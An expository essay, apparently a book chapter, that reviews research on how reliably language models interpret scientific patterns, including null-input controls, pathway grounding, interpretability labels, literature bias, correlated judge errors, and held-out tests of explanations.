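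All five models are now old, and the nearest result for newer ones comes from a different task. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, tested nine models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, alongside human participants. In one experiment, the model reads 39 statements about two communities of animals. Good behaviour accounts for 18 of the 26 statements about the larger community and 9 of the 13 about the smaller one, which is the same proportion. The model then chooses a teammate from one of the communities. Most models chose the larger community significantly more than half the time, and they generally did so more often than people. Mai and colleagues interpret this to mean that the models inferred a link between the larger community and good behaviour that the statements don't support.

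However, choosing the larger community can be sensible. A standard way to estimate a proportion without strong priors is to add one imaginary good statement and one bad one, which gives 19 out of 28 (67.9 per cent) for the larger community and 10 out of 15 (66.7 per cent) for the smaller. The difference is tiny, but someone who must choose should still pick the larger every time. Mai and colleagues also excluded answers that made no choice, so their experiment can't show how often a model would decline. In another of their tasks, models rated how strongly two events in an ambiguous story were connected, and tended to see more of a connection than people did. This is closer to an interpreter's job, but the stories contain suggestive coincidences, so it isn't clear that "no connection" is the right answer. How readily the newest models would explain a random series is still an open question.

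### From a gene list to a biological story

Many experiments in biology produce a list of genes, such as those that are more active in diseased tissue than in healthy tissue. Enrichment analysis compares the list with databases of pathways, which are groups of genes that work together in a process, and identifies the pathways that overlap with the list more than expected by chance. A biologist then uses the result to propose an explanation of the disease. With a language model, a researcher can skip the enrichment analysis by pasting in the genes and asking what they have in common.

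Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025) ran an early null-input test in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*. They took 100 gene sets from Gene Ontology, a database whose curators group genes by function. For each set, they made one version with half the genes replaced at random and another with entirely random genes. They asked five models to name the genes' shared function and give a confidence score from 0 to 1. The prompt told the models to answer "system of unrelated proteins" if their confidence was zero.

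GPT-4's confidence in its answer was medium or high for 96 per cent of the real sets, and it declined to name 87 per cent of the random ones. At most 13 per cent of the random sets therefore received a confident name, so the likelihood ratio of a confident name is at least 96/13, or 7.4. With 100 sets of each kind, the true rate for random sets could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 21 per cent, which would put the ratio between about 4.5 and 13.5.

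The other four models (GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mixtral Instruct and Llama 2 70B) did worse and gave confident names to random sets. GPT-3.5's names for the real sets were about as close to the curators' names as GPT-4's were, so a benchmark of only real sets would have rated the two models about equally. These models are now outdated, but a model that explains real patterns well still can't be assumed to reject false ones.

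Hu and colleagues also ran a standard enrichment analysis on the same sets. It found the correct function for every real set, which is unsurprising because those sets came from the database it searched. It also returned a significant result for 27 per cent of the random sets, so its likelihood ratio was 3.7, lower than GPT-4's. The 27 per cent is odd because the analysis corrected for multiple tests, and so should produce a significant result for only about 5 per cent of lists in which nothing is enriched.

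A model can reject random lists and still attach the wrong pathway to a good one. Ye (2026), in *PathGround*, looks for this with software that checks each pathway a model names for three separate errors:

- The pathway may not exist in KEGG or Reactome, two large pathway databases.
- The pathway may exist, but the genes on the list don't support it. Ye requires at least three of them to belong to the pathway, and the overlap must either be unlikely by chance or make up at least 8 per cent of the list.
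- The model's one-sentence reason may overclaim, by saying that a pathway is activated or causes something when the genes merely belong to it.

Ye built 229 gene lists from the two databases. Of these, 162 are clean, with all genes from one pathway. Another 33 are noisy, with 14 genes from one pathway and 6 from outside it. Fourteen mixed lists combine two pathways equally, and 14 decoy lists add 5 genes from a famous pathway to 15 from a less prominent one. The last six imitate the messier results of a real experiment.

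GPT-4.1 rarely made up a pathway. Of the pathways it named, 96.7 per cent exist, but the genes supported only 70.8 per cent. About nine in ten of its unsupported claims therefore named a real pathway, so finding the name in a database is weak evidence that the genes support it (likelihood ratio 1.13). Ye also drew titles from the databases at random. They all passed the same lookup, but the genes supported only 4.8 per cent of them.

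Cautious wording also did not help distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones. GPT-4.1 used cautious language, such as "involved in", for 91.2 per cent of its supported claims and 93.8 per cent of its unsupported ones, a ratio of 0.97. Outright overclaiming was rare, but the software checks only for particular verbs and would miss a phrase like "plays a central role in".

Noise accounted for surprisingly little of this. The genes supported 72 per cent of claims on the clean lists, 63 per cent on the noisy ones and 64 per cent on the decoys. There were enough good answers to meet the prompt's demand for at least three pathways, even when the genes came from one. The enrichment analysis that Ye ran for comparison named five pathways per list, and the genes supported 97.9 per cent of those. The threshold of three genes matters more. Support for GPT-4.1's claims rises to 84.6 per cent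 if two genes are enough and falls to 49.9 per cent if five are required. Support stays well below the existence rate at every setting Ye tried.

A few well-known genes in a decoy list could lead GPT-4.1 to name a pathway that had little or no support in the list. One list had 15 genes from the citric acid cycle, which cells use to release energy, plus a few connected with interferon, an immune system signal. GPT-4.1 added "Interferon Signaling" to its answer, although only two genes on the list belong to that pathway. For another list, it named an immune pathway that shared no genes with the list. It still found the main pathway in 13 of the 14 decoy lists.

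In the other test, Ye shuffled the order of the genes in 60 of the lists. The order has no biological meaning, yet GPT-4.1 named the same set of pathways only 27 per cent of the time. Removing a fifth of the genes changed its answers about as much. Ye can't fully rule out that some of this is random variation in OpenAI's service. Sending the same list twice in the same order would show how much. Either way, a biologist who gets a confident answer about a secondary pathway has a fair chance of getting a different one by asking again.

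PathGround doesn't include any entirely random gene lists, so it can't provide a newer figure to compare with GPT-4's 87 per cent. It also tests only one language model, and "supported" means only that the genes overlap with a database entry. *Automated Enrichment Analysis with GraphRAG* (2026) describes a system in which a language model interprets enrichment results. Its faithfulness score has a similar limitation, because it measures consistency with the evidence that the model received "rather than biological correctness".

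### Labels for the inside of a neural network

Some researchers use language models to interpret other neural networks. A network has thousands of internal numbers that change as it reads text. A feature is one of these numbers, or a combination of them, that seems to respond to a particular kind of content. The language model reads the passages in which a feature was most active and writes a label for it, such as "units of time". Researchers usually score the label by how well it predicts when the feature will be active.

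One feature can respond to several unrelated things, so in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) sort the passages for each feature into five groups and have Gemini 1.5 Pro label each group. The score is the chance that a text written to match the label activates the feature more strongly than an ordinary text does, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The researchers ran two controls on GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. In one, Gemini labelled groups of unrelated sentences. In the other, they swapped genuine labels between features.

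| Labels | Best of the five labels | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Written for unrelated sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Swapped between features | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The scores fall in both controls, as they should if the genuine labels carry information about the features. But meaningless labels still score 0.65 or more when only the best of five counts, because picking the highest of several scores inflates the result, as it does when picking the best of a thousand subgroups. So 0.85 should be compared with 0.68, not 0.5. In two of the other networks that Kopf and colleagues studied, the best genuine labels scored only 0.57 and 0.54, less than the meaningless labels did in GPT-2 XL. The networks differ, so this doesn't prove that those labels are worthless, but those two networks need their own controls.

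Kopf and colleagues expected Gemini to be unable to find a coherent theme in unrelated sentences. They report how its labels scored, but not how often it declined to write one. Their control therefore shows that the scoring can detect bad labels, but not whether Gemini can detect them.

### A network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used a more revealing control. They compared Pythia language models of different sizes with versions that had random internal settings and had learned nothing. They extracted features from both kinds with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large collection. A version of Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each feature, then used the labels to identify where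 the features were active.

In the largest Pythia model, the labels scored about as well for the random, untrained networks as for the trained one, so the method failed this test. It passed a separate control in which Heap and colleagues fed the trained network random numbers in place of words, and the scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

The likely reason is that an untrained network is still given real text. If a word always enters the network as the same list of numbers, some feature will probably respond to that word, even if the rest of the network is random, and a label naming that word would be accurate. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few specific words or word fragments, while in the later layers of the trained network they responded to more varied text. The interpreter found a real regularity in the text, but a high score can't show that the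 network learned it.

Heap and colleagues do not conclude that features from trained networks are meaningless. They cite earlier work in which such comparisons did separate trained networks from random ones, using a very small language model and networks that play chess. Their results for the smaller Pythia models are consistent with the earlier language model result, because the random versions scored relatively low. Trained and random networks seem to become harder to tell apart as the networks get larger.

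Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by randomising the sparse autoencoder but not the language model. In their best-known comparison, they kept each feature's direction (the pattern of activity it stands for) close to a random starting point. The labels of these features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for features without this restriction.

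This is less damaging than it sounds. Each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees and still count as "close", which leaves a good deal of room for learning. More importantly, the restriction didn't apply to the part of the autoencoder that determines when a feature is active, which is what the labels have to predict. When Korznikov and colleagues froze that part at random values, only about 30 per cent of the features had labels that scored above 0.7. So the score distinguishes learned features from random ones if the control randomises what the label describes. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a verdict on the method.

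### Flukes that sound plausible

GPT-4 could reject random gene sets because its training text described the genes, and most genes picked at random have little to do with each other. A crop table gives an interpreter much less reason to reject a pattern, because even a pattern from a shuffled table will involve humidity, wind, nitrogen or irrigation, all of which could easily affect yield. An interpreter that reliably rejects random gene sets might therefore still explain nearly every chance pattern in crop data, and the only way to find out is to test it on shuffled crop data.

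When a model does succeed in rejecting noise, it does so by using background knowledge, so an agronomist who has already used that knowledge to set the prior odds shouldn't count the model's refusal as separate evidence.

An interpreter could also reject every shuffled pattern and still explain an artefact. Suppose broken wind sensors record a speed of zero, and sensors break most often in irrigated fields, which have damp air and high yields. The table would then contain a real association between high yields and "calm, humid" fields, and the interpreter would explain it by the wind. The null-input test can't expose this error or rule out the soil explanation, because shuffling the yields removes every association with yield.

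A different kind of decoy would test the explanation more directly. The agronomist could keep the conditions of the humidity pattern but reverse its direction, telling the interpreter that calm, humid fields yielded 34 per cent less than average. That result also has a plausible explanation, since many fungal diseases thrive in still, damp air. If the interpreter explains the false result as confidently as the true one, its account of why low wind helps is no evidence that low wind helps.

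## When the literature or a second model counts as independent

An agronomist who doubts the interpreter's account of wind and humidity can check it against published papers or ask another language model. Agreement from either is weaker evidence than agreement from a source independent of the interpreter, because the interpreter learned its agronomy from published papers and the other model probably learned from much the same text.

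Yang and colleagues treat independence as a matter of degree. They ask researchers to state which of six things differ between a claim and its check (data, model family, instrument, protocol, analysis and institution) instead of counting how many evaluators agreed. Two reviewers can run on the same underlying model, for example, and a replication can reuse the original protocol and analysis. Here is how some checks on the humidity pattern compare:

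| Check | What differs | Errors that could survive |
|---|---|---|
| The interpreter grades its own explanation | Nothing | Any mistake the model can't recognise |
| Another company's language model grades it | Model family | Misconceptions in both models' training text, faults in the table |
| An earlier paper analysed the same public table | Analysis, institution | A fluke in the table, broken wind sensors |
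| The pattern holds in held-out rows | Data, in part | Broken sensors, better soil in the calm fields |
| Another team observes new fields with its own sensors | Data, instrument, institution | Better soil in the calm fields |

Checking a claim against a different source helps only if the difference bears on a way the claim could be wrong. If the wind sensors are broken, asking ten more language models to check the claim won't reveal the fault, but measuring the wind in the fields with a hand-held meter might.

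### When the literature agrees

An interpreter can usually find papers that fit its explanation. Sometimes those papers used the same dataset as the engine, as with the hearing-loss pattern, and counting them as support is data reuse.

Papers based on other data can mislead too, because journals publish relatively few studies that find no effect. Suppose 20 groups test a false claim, each with a 5 per cent false positive rate, and journals publish only the positive results. The chance that at least one supporting paper appears is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If the claim is true and each group has 80 per cent power, a supporting paper is almost certain to appear. Finding one therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. A positive result from a single study with the same error rates would have a ratio of 16 if the journal had agreed to publish the study whatever it found.

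*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that hold up. For psychology, Chauhan takes 92 per cent for the first figure and 36 per cent for the second, which comes from a project that tried to replicate 100 studies. The gap is therefore 56 percentage points. Chauhan acknowledges that this estimate is rough, and a failed replication doesn't prove the original finding false. Chauhan also calculates that an AI research pipeline could amplify such a gap by a factor of 2.18, but this is the product of three assumed multipliers (1.4 for retrieving papers, 1.3 for summarising them and 1.2 for evaluating the results), which nobody has measured in a working system.

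Chauhan's hypothetical example concerns ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. Someone who asked an AI system for ways to improve self-control might get an answer based on the original claim, many follow-up experiments and several review articles, all of which agree. In 2016, a large preregistered study across many laboratories found little support for the effect. If the system retrieves only the earlier papers, it will propose a research programme that has already failed. This failure is famous enough that a current model's training data probably covers it. The worse cases are likely to be effects that nobody has tried to replicate, or whose replication attempts were never published.

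Language models may add to the imbalance. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, gave 26 models the background and central puzzle of scientific preprints and asked for hypotheses. In 0.8 per cent of the preprints, the human authors had proposed that an expected effect was absent, and every model proposed this much less often. For 90.6 per cent of those preprints, none of the 26 models did so.

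An interpreter can also draw on published results from memory without citing them. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested how models separate what a text says from what they already know. They wrote short texts about ordinary people, gave those people the names of 995 public figures, and asked three models to record each person's occupation, age and country using only the text. When the text contradicted the public figure's real details, all three models followed the text. When the text gave no relevant information (for instance, only that the person had joined a choir), GPT-5.6 Luna often filled the gap from memory. It gave the public figure's occupation 17 percentage points more often than when the person had a made-up name, and the public figure's age bracket 15 points more often. The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, didn't do this.

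Of the labels that GPT-5.6 Luna supplied from memory, 98.6 per cent were true of the celebrity, but the text supported none of them. Comparing the labels with an encyclopedia would therefore have confirmed nearly all of them. Similarly, if an interpreter sees a well-known cancer gene in a list of genes and writes that it promotes tumour growth, a literature search will confirm the claim, but this is not evidence that the gene does so in this dataset.

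When Wang and Song promised a bonus for every specific answer, the rate of answers from memory rose by 12.4 percentage points. A prompt that demands an explanation for every pattern creates a similar incentive. Replacing the names with a placeholder eliminated the effect, as did a reminder that the person might only share a celebrity's name. A researcher could similarly rename humidity and wind in a crop table as X1 and X2. The interpreter couldn't explain much then, but whatever it wrote would have to come from the table.

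Language models also suggest well-known findings more readily than obscure ones. *The unacknowledged co-author* (Postacchini, Pacheco-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in plant metabolomics, where researchers use mass spectrometers to detect thousands of chemicals in a plant extract, most of them unidentified. A researcher might ask a language model about a signal at mass 611.16 in strawberries, and the model might confidently suggest rutin, a common plant compound. Rutin is a reasonable guess, but other compounds with the same chemical formula have the same mass. Models learn from a literature that mostly covers a limited set of well-studied compounds, so they suggest those more often than the plants' chemistry warrants. The paper cites a benchmark of 25 language models, which found accuracy gaps of more than 20 percentage points between well-studied and little-studied compounds.

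Once a few signals have familiar names, a familiar pathway will seem to connect them. If the researcher publishes that account, it joins the literature that later models learn from and cite. Postacchini and colleagues' opinion piece presents no new data, and they don't know how often this happens. They ask researchers to disclose the prompts and outputs, compare each suggested compound with measured spectra in a reference database, and look up each pathway in a curated database. Comparing spectra seems a much stronger check than looking up pathways because it adds another measurement. Looking up a pathway mostly confirms that it exists, and nearly all the unsupported pathways that GPT-4.1 named in Ye's tests did exist.

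### What a second approval adds

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. If the judges accept false claims with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, then

P(both accept) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose 20 of 100 interpretations are correct, and each of two judges accepts 90 per cent of the correct ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. One approval has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and raises the chance that an interpretation is correct from 20 to 53 per cent. The value of the second approval depends on how strongly the two judges' verdicts are correlated. The table uses the same formula for correct and wrong interpretations.

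| Correlation between errors | Wrong ones both accept | Correct ones both accept | Second approval multiplies the odds by | Chance that an interpretation is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 81% | 4.5 | 84% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 83% | 2.3 | 72% |
| 0.39 | 10% | 85% | 1.8 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 88% | 1.2 | 57% |
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 1 | 53% |

With a correlation of 0.8, the second judge accepts 84 per cent of the wrong interpretations that the first judge accepted. Its approval then raises the chance that an interpretation is correct by only four percentage points.

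Measured correlations between different models are lower than that. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge true and false statements, and the errors in their written answers had an average correlation of 0.25. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found a correlation of 0.39. A second model's approval is therefore some evidence, but roughly half as much as an independent judge's approval would be. Neither experiment used scientific explanations, for which the correlation could be quite different.

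Adding more judges helps less and less. By the formula Kamitani and Shirakawa use for correlated results, Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding any number of similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

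Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be defensible minority readings. But the result was similar on an easier task, where the panel was right 89 per cent of the time and was equivalent to 2.5 independent judges.

Researchers often choose a judge from another company in the hope that it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Under the formula, accuracy can matter more than diversity. In the example with 100 interpretations,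 removing a correlation of 0.25 would cut the share of wrong interpretations that both judges accept from 8 to 4 per cent. Keeping the correlation but halving each judge's error rate on wrong interpretations would cut it to about 3 per cent.

More accurate models also tend to share more of their remaining mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choices would match a third of the time. The rate was higher for accurate models, even those from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and a few answer keys are probably mistaken. If a key is mistaken, good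 models that agree on the correct answer would be counted as sharing an error.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give two judges a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both judges accept both statements, they must share an error. The reversed humidity pattern could be used in the same way. If both judges approve an explanation of why low wind raises yield in humid fields and another of why low wind lowers it, both are wrong about at least one explanation. The method can't detect the error when judges accept the false statement and reject the true one, because that looks the same as being right.

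### When a model grades its own work

Several experiments have found that language models prefer their own answers. This may be favouritism, but a model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better, or because the question is too hard for it to judge. To separate these explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions that a judge had got wrong and measured how often it preferred its own wrong answer to a better one. They then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge that was only confused would choose the other model's wrong answer about as often as its own.

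In one reading test, Llama 4 Scout's preference for its own wrong answers was 35 per cent, but subtracting its preference for other models' wrong answers left only 6.5 percentage points. Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies and found that uncertainty accounted for 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference on average. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Most of the models were small or are now old.

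Some favouritism seems to remain. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examines judges that grade with a checklist, which should leave less room for taste. It reports that judges still favoured their own outputs on programming tasks, even over outputs that were equally predictable to them. The bias was strongest for outputs that a judge recognised as its own.

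The remedy depends on whether a model accepts its own wrong answers because of favouritism or because the question is too hard for it. A judge from another company removes the favouritism, but it may be just as unreliable if the question is too hard for both models. Roytburg and colleagues' result is hardly reassuring about self-grading, because a model still accepts wrong answers when a question is too hard for it to judge, and these tend to be the questions it answered wrongly itself.

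### A search that follows the model's surprise

In AutoDiscovery, Ai2's system for open-ended research, a language model's judgement steers the search itself. The system looks for results that change the model's mind. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, describe a branching tree of hypotheses, which the system extends by repeating five steps:

1. The search algorithm picks a branch that has produced many surprises or that it has rarely explored.
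2. GPT-4o reads the earlier results on that branch and proposes a new experiment and hypothesis.
3. GPT-4o writes the analysis code, a computer runs it on the dataset, and GPT-4o interprets and reviews the output.
4. GPT-4o answers several times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the results and then with them.
5. If its average belief has crossed 50 per cent, the algorithm records a surprise and credits the whole branch.

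Suppose GPT-4o answers ten times in each round of step 4. Without the results, it answers "true" three times. The algorithm adds one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false", which gives a belief of 4 in 12, or 33 per cent. With the results, GPT-4o answers "true" nine times. Pooling both rounds with the two imaginary answers gives 13 in 22, or 59 per cent, so the change counts as a surprise.

This loop isn't completely closed, because GPT-4o can't choose what the code finds in the data. But the same model proposes the hypothesis, designs the test, interprets the output and reports how much its belief changed, and the same dataset is used to test up to 500 hypotheses. The claim and the check share all six things that Yang and colleagues list.

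Searching for surprises is also risky because a result that contradicts the model's predictions may be a discovery, a fluke or a fault in the data. If all 500 hypotheses were false and each test had a 5 per cent false positive rate, about 25 would pass by chance, and the search would favour any that GPT-4o had rated unlikely. In practice, the surprises more often occurred when GPT-4o had predicted an effect that the data didn't support. Those results can also be wrong if the dataset is too small to detect the effect.

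Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, which they chose partly for their links to leading publications. The system found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than other search methods. The search looked for results that changed GPT-4o's beliefs and was scored on the same changes, so the test shows that the search is efficient but not that its discoveries are true.

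The human evaluation used hypotheses from four of the datasets, each rated by three people with master's degrees or doctorates in technical subjects. They found 67 per cent of AutoDiscovery's surprising results surprising. When the search instead rewarded results that GPT-4o directly called surprising, interesting or useful, the figure was between 11 and 21 per cent. Measuring a change in the model's answers therefore works much better than asking for its opinion. (The 67 per cent is slightly higher than the rate at every level of familiarity with the subject, which a simple average couldn't be, so Agarwal and colleagues must have combined the ratings in some other way.)

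A result that surprises a person can still be false. In a separate check of 175 experiments on one dataset, two annotators judged that about 98 per cent had a valid design and code that implemented it faithfully. This makes coding errors an unlikely explanation for most results on that dataset, but a correctly coded test can still detect a pattern that arose by chance.

Students at the University of Washington had to go further when they used AutoDiscovery in a materials science class in spring 2026. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes four of the ten projects:

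- **Batteries:** AutoDiscovery suggested that routine diagnostic tests might themselves wear out lithium batteries. The students found that this was based on a correlation and would need a controlled experiment.
- **Polymers:** In six million simulations, the system found an apparent exception to an old rule about where two ways of estimating an atom's charge disagree most. The students traced the rule to its original paper and found no published explanation for the exception.
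- **Proteins:** The system suggested that light-sensitive segments work best when a few strong contacts anchor them to a protein. This held for every design the students had tested in the laboratory and matched a known principle of protein binding.
- **Nuclear reactors:** With 24,000 simulated reactor configurations, about half of the hypotheses were illogical and none was worth pursuing. With real measurements, the system produced about 15 possible leads.

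The protein result sounds the most convincing, but Ai2 doesn't explain whether AutoDiscovery had already analysed the same laboratory results. If it had, the agreement came from reusing data. Ai2 blames the synthetic numbers for the reactor result, because the system gauges surprise against real-world measurements. That is plausible, but it suggests another weakness of the method, since GPT-4o's surprise reflects its own expectations more than the reactors if those expectations don't suit the data. Ai2 makes AutoDiscovery and chose which projects to describe, so the other six may have gone worse.

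### How well automated judges agree with scientists

Scientists could in principle check a language model's judgement against their own. Bao and colleagues did this on a large scale. They invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the puzzles in their own papers. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers, producing 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue the idea.

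Three automated judges used the same scales. No judge's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any scale, so they accounted for at most 12 per cent of the variation in those ratings. The judges gave nearly everything a moderately high score, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Two of the judges also rated the authors' own hypotheses for novelty, and both rated them less novel than the models' hypotheses. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the authors' hypotheses an average of 4.36 out of 9 and the models' 6.67, while DeepSeek R1 gave them 6.20 and 7.30. A discovery system that relied on such a judge to label findings "novel" would probably overuse the label.

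All three judges date from 2025, and newer ones seem to do better. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and GPT-6 Astra rated 72 research ideas generated with that model. Averaged over six qualities, GPT-6 Astra's ratings correlated at 0.59 with the experts', and the experts' ratings correlated at 0.57 with each other. The model matched the experts' level of agreement on every quality except soundness, which matters most for whether an interpretation is right and which the experts also agreed on least.

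Nobody in either study knew which ideas were true, so a judgment could agree with the experts and still be wrong. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey also gave higher probabilities to hypotheses that resembled their own. A judge trained to match them might learn that preference along with their expertise. Bao and colleagues trained such a judge, and it predicted the scientists' preferences better than the scientists predicted each other's.

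### Evidence that a model's judgement carries information

To test whether a model's judgement tracks the truth, researchers need claims whose truth they can establish. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, used tables that record the performance of every neural network in a large family of designs. Language models proposed claims, for example that one change to a network helps more when another component is present, and the researchers looked up whether each was true. In the main table, 198 of 1,740 possible claims are true, so a claim picked at random would be true 11 per cent of the time.

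Claude Sonnet was right 79 per cent of the time when it simply proposed ten claims. Knowing that Sonnet had proposed a claim raised the odds that it was true by a factor of about 29. Sonnet may have read about these networks, because the table has been public since 2020, and some types of claim are easier than others. Even so, this is far better than guessing, and the claims are about interactions, like the claim about wind and humidity.

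In the preregistered tests, Yang and Shi had Sonnet draft 30 claims and then choose ten of them in a separate step, which raised the share of true claims to 83 per cent. A panel of other models estimated in advance how likely each claim was to be true. The number of true claims per run exceeded the panel's expectation by 1.8 more than it did with the simple method. The panel played no part in choosing the claims, so a model can improve its own list without outside feedback. The size of the gain is uncertain because the same few claims kept recurring across runs.

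In the same study, Yang and Shi used an optimizer to find instructions that would earn high novelty and quality scores from a language model judge. The scores rose for every model they tested, while the share of true claims fell by 46 to 68 per cent. They tried only one such set of instructions, but the drop appeared in every comparison. A judge's scores may be informative about ordinary claims but stop being so once a system searches for claims that will score highly.

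Models can also forecast experiments whose results they can't have read. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a study by Hewitt and colleagues, in which GPT-4 predicted the effects of preregistered survey experiments in the United States. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.85. It was similarly high for unpublished studies, but low for field experiments and for differences between demographic groups. Forecasting is harder in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (2026) reports that some models slightly outperformed human experts at predicting experiments published after their training, but that the models' confidence was a very poor indicator of their accuracy.

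The strongest recent evidence comes from Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*. They gave AI agents the full description of a set of laboratory experiments and up to eight hours to rank them by outcome, for example by how well different battery fluids conduct electricity. Sixteen of the 116 tasks came from unpublished experiments, so the agents couldn't remember or look up the results. On those tasks, 12 of the 13 agent configurations did significantly better than chance.

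On the 100 public tasks, the agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.33 with the measurements and 0.52 with each other. If two agents' rankings had only the true outcomes in common, they would have a correlation of only about 0.33 × 0.33, or 0.11. The rest comes from shared assumptions, often simple rules that more of some property means more of the outcome. By the same rough arithmetic, averaging the rankings of any number of such agents would raise the correlation with the measurements to at most 0.33 ÷ √0.52, or 0.46. Consulting more agents would help a little, but their agreement would make the answer look much more certain than it is.

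An agronomist can use this ability by asking a second model for a forecast before showing it the result. The agronomist could give it only a description of the region and the columns, and ask whether calm, humid fields yield more than windy, humid ones. If the model gets such questions right 65 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true, its agreement with the result has a likelihood ratio of 65 to 35, or about 1.9. That holds only if the model hasn't seen the pattern and the agronomist hasn't already counted the same background knowledge in the prior odds.

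## Testing an interpretation on held-out evidence

Researchers can test an interpretation as they would a forecast, by writing it down and then checking whether it holds on data that neither the automated analysis nor the language model has used. They first have to decide whether they want to test the pattern or the explanation for it, because a pattern can recur even if the explanation is wrong.

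In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), Movva, Peng and colleagues searched speeches from the 2005 to 2007 US Congress for themes that predict the speaker's party, and checked the themes on 12,000 held-out speeches. Speeches with the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", a routine request to skip a formal step, were 30 percentage points more likely to come from a Republican.

Movva and colleagues list the phrase without explaining it, but an interpreter might easily conclude that Republicans cared more about consensus. Another explanation is that Republicans had the majority in both chambers, and the majority party makes most of the procedural requests. More speeches from the same Congress can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict that the pattern will recur. Democrats controlled the next Congress, so its speeches could provide a test. If the procedural explanation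 is right, Democrats should have used the phrase more than Republicans in that Congress.

### From an interpretation to a test

A test of the interpretation itself takes six steps:

1. Write down the interpretation in its exact wording before anyone opens the test data.
2. List the rival explanations and find a measurement on which they disagree.
3. Keep the test data away from the engine, the interpreter and anyone who writes their prompts.
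4. Set the pass rule, and work out how often a false interpretation would meet it.
5. Run the test once.
6. Report the result either way, along with the number of other interpretations tested.

In an invented example, an engine searches 14,000 patient records from one hospital. It reports that 21 per cent of patients whose blood test shows high potassium and low sugar come back to hospital within 30 days, compared with 12 per cent of other patients. The interpreter's explanation is that many of these patients have undiagnosed underactive adrenal glands, which can cause both readings.

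The researchers first check the pattern on 6,000 held-out records from the same hospital. Of these patients, 180 have the two readings, and 36 of those (20 per cent) came back. About 22 would have come back at the ordinary rate of 12 per cent. The p-value is roughly 0.001, so the pattern is very probably real.

The explanation has at least two serious rivals. If a blood sample waits for hours before the laboratory tests it, potassium leaks out of the cells and the cells use up the sugar, so healthy blood can give the same readings. Kidney disease also raises potassium, and it can lower blood sugar in patients who take insulin, because the insulin stays in the body longer. The researchers write down what each explanation predicts for new patients with the pattern:

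| Measurement | Underactive adrenal glands | Delayed samples | Kidney disease and insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to hospital within 30 days | More often | More often | More often |
| Second sample, tested at once | Usually still abnormal | Usually normal | Usually still abnormal |
| Poor response to a hormone that stimulates the adrenal glands | At least 30% of patients | About 10% | About 10% |

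A held-out set of records tests the first row, which cannot help choose between the explanations. The third row separates the interpreter's explanation from both rivals, so the researchers plan to give the hormone test to 40 new patients at a second hospital. The interpretation passes if at least 8 respond poorly. It has a 94 per cent chance of passing if 30 per cent of such patients respond poorly, and a 4 per cent chance if only 10 per cent do, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is about 22.

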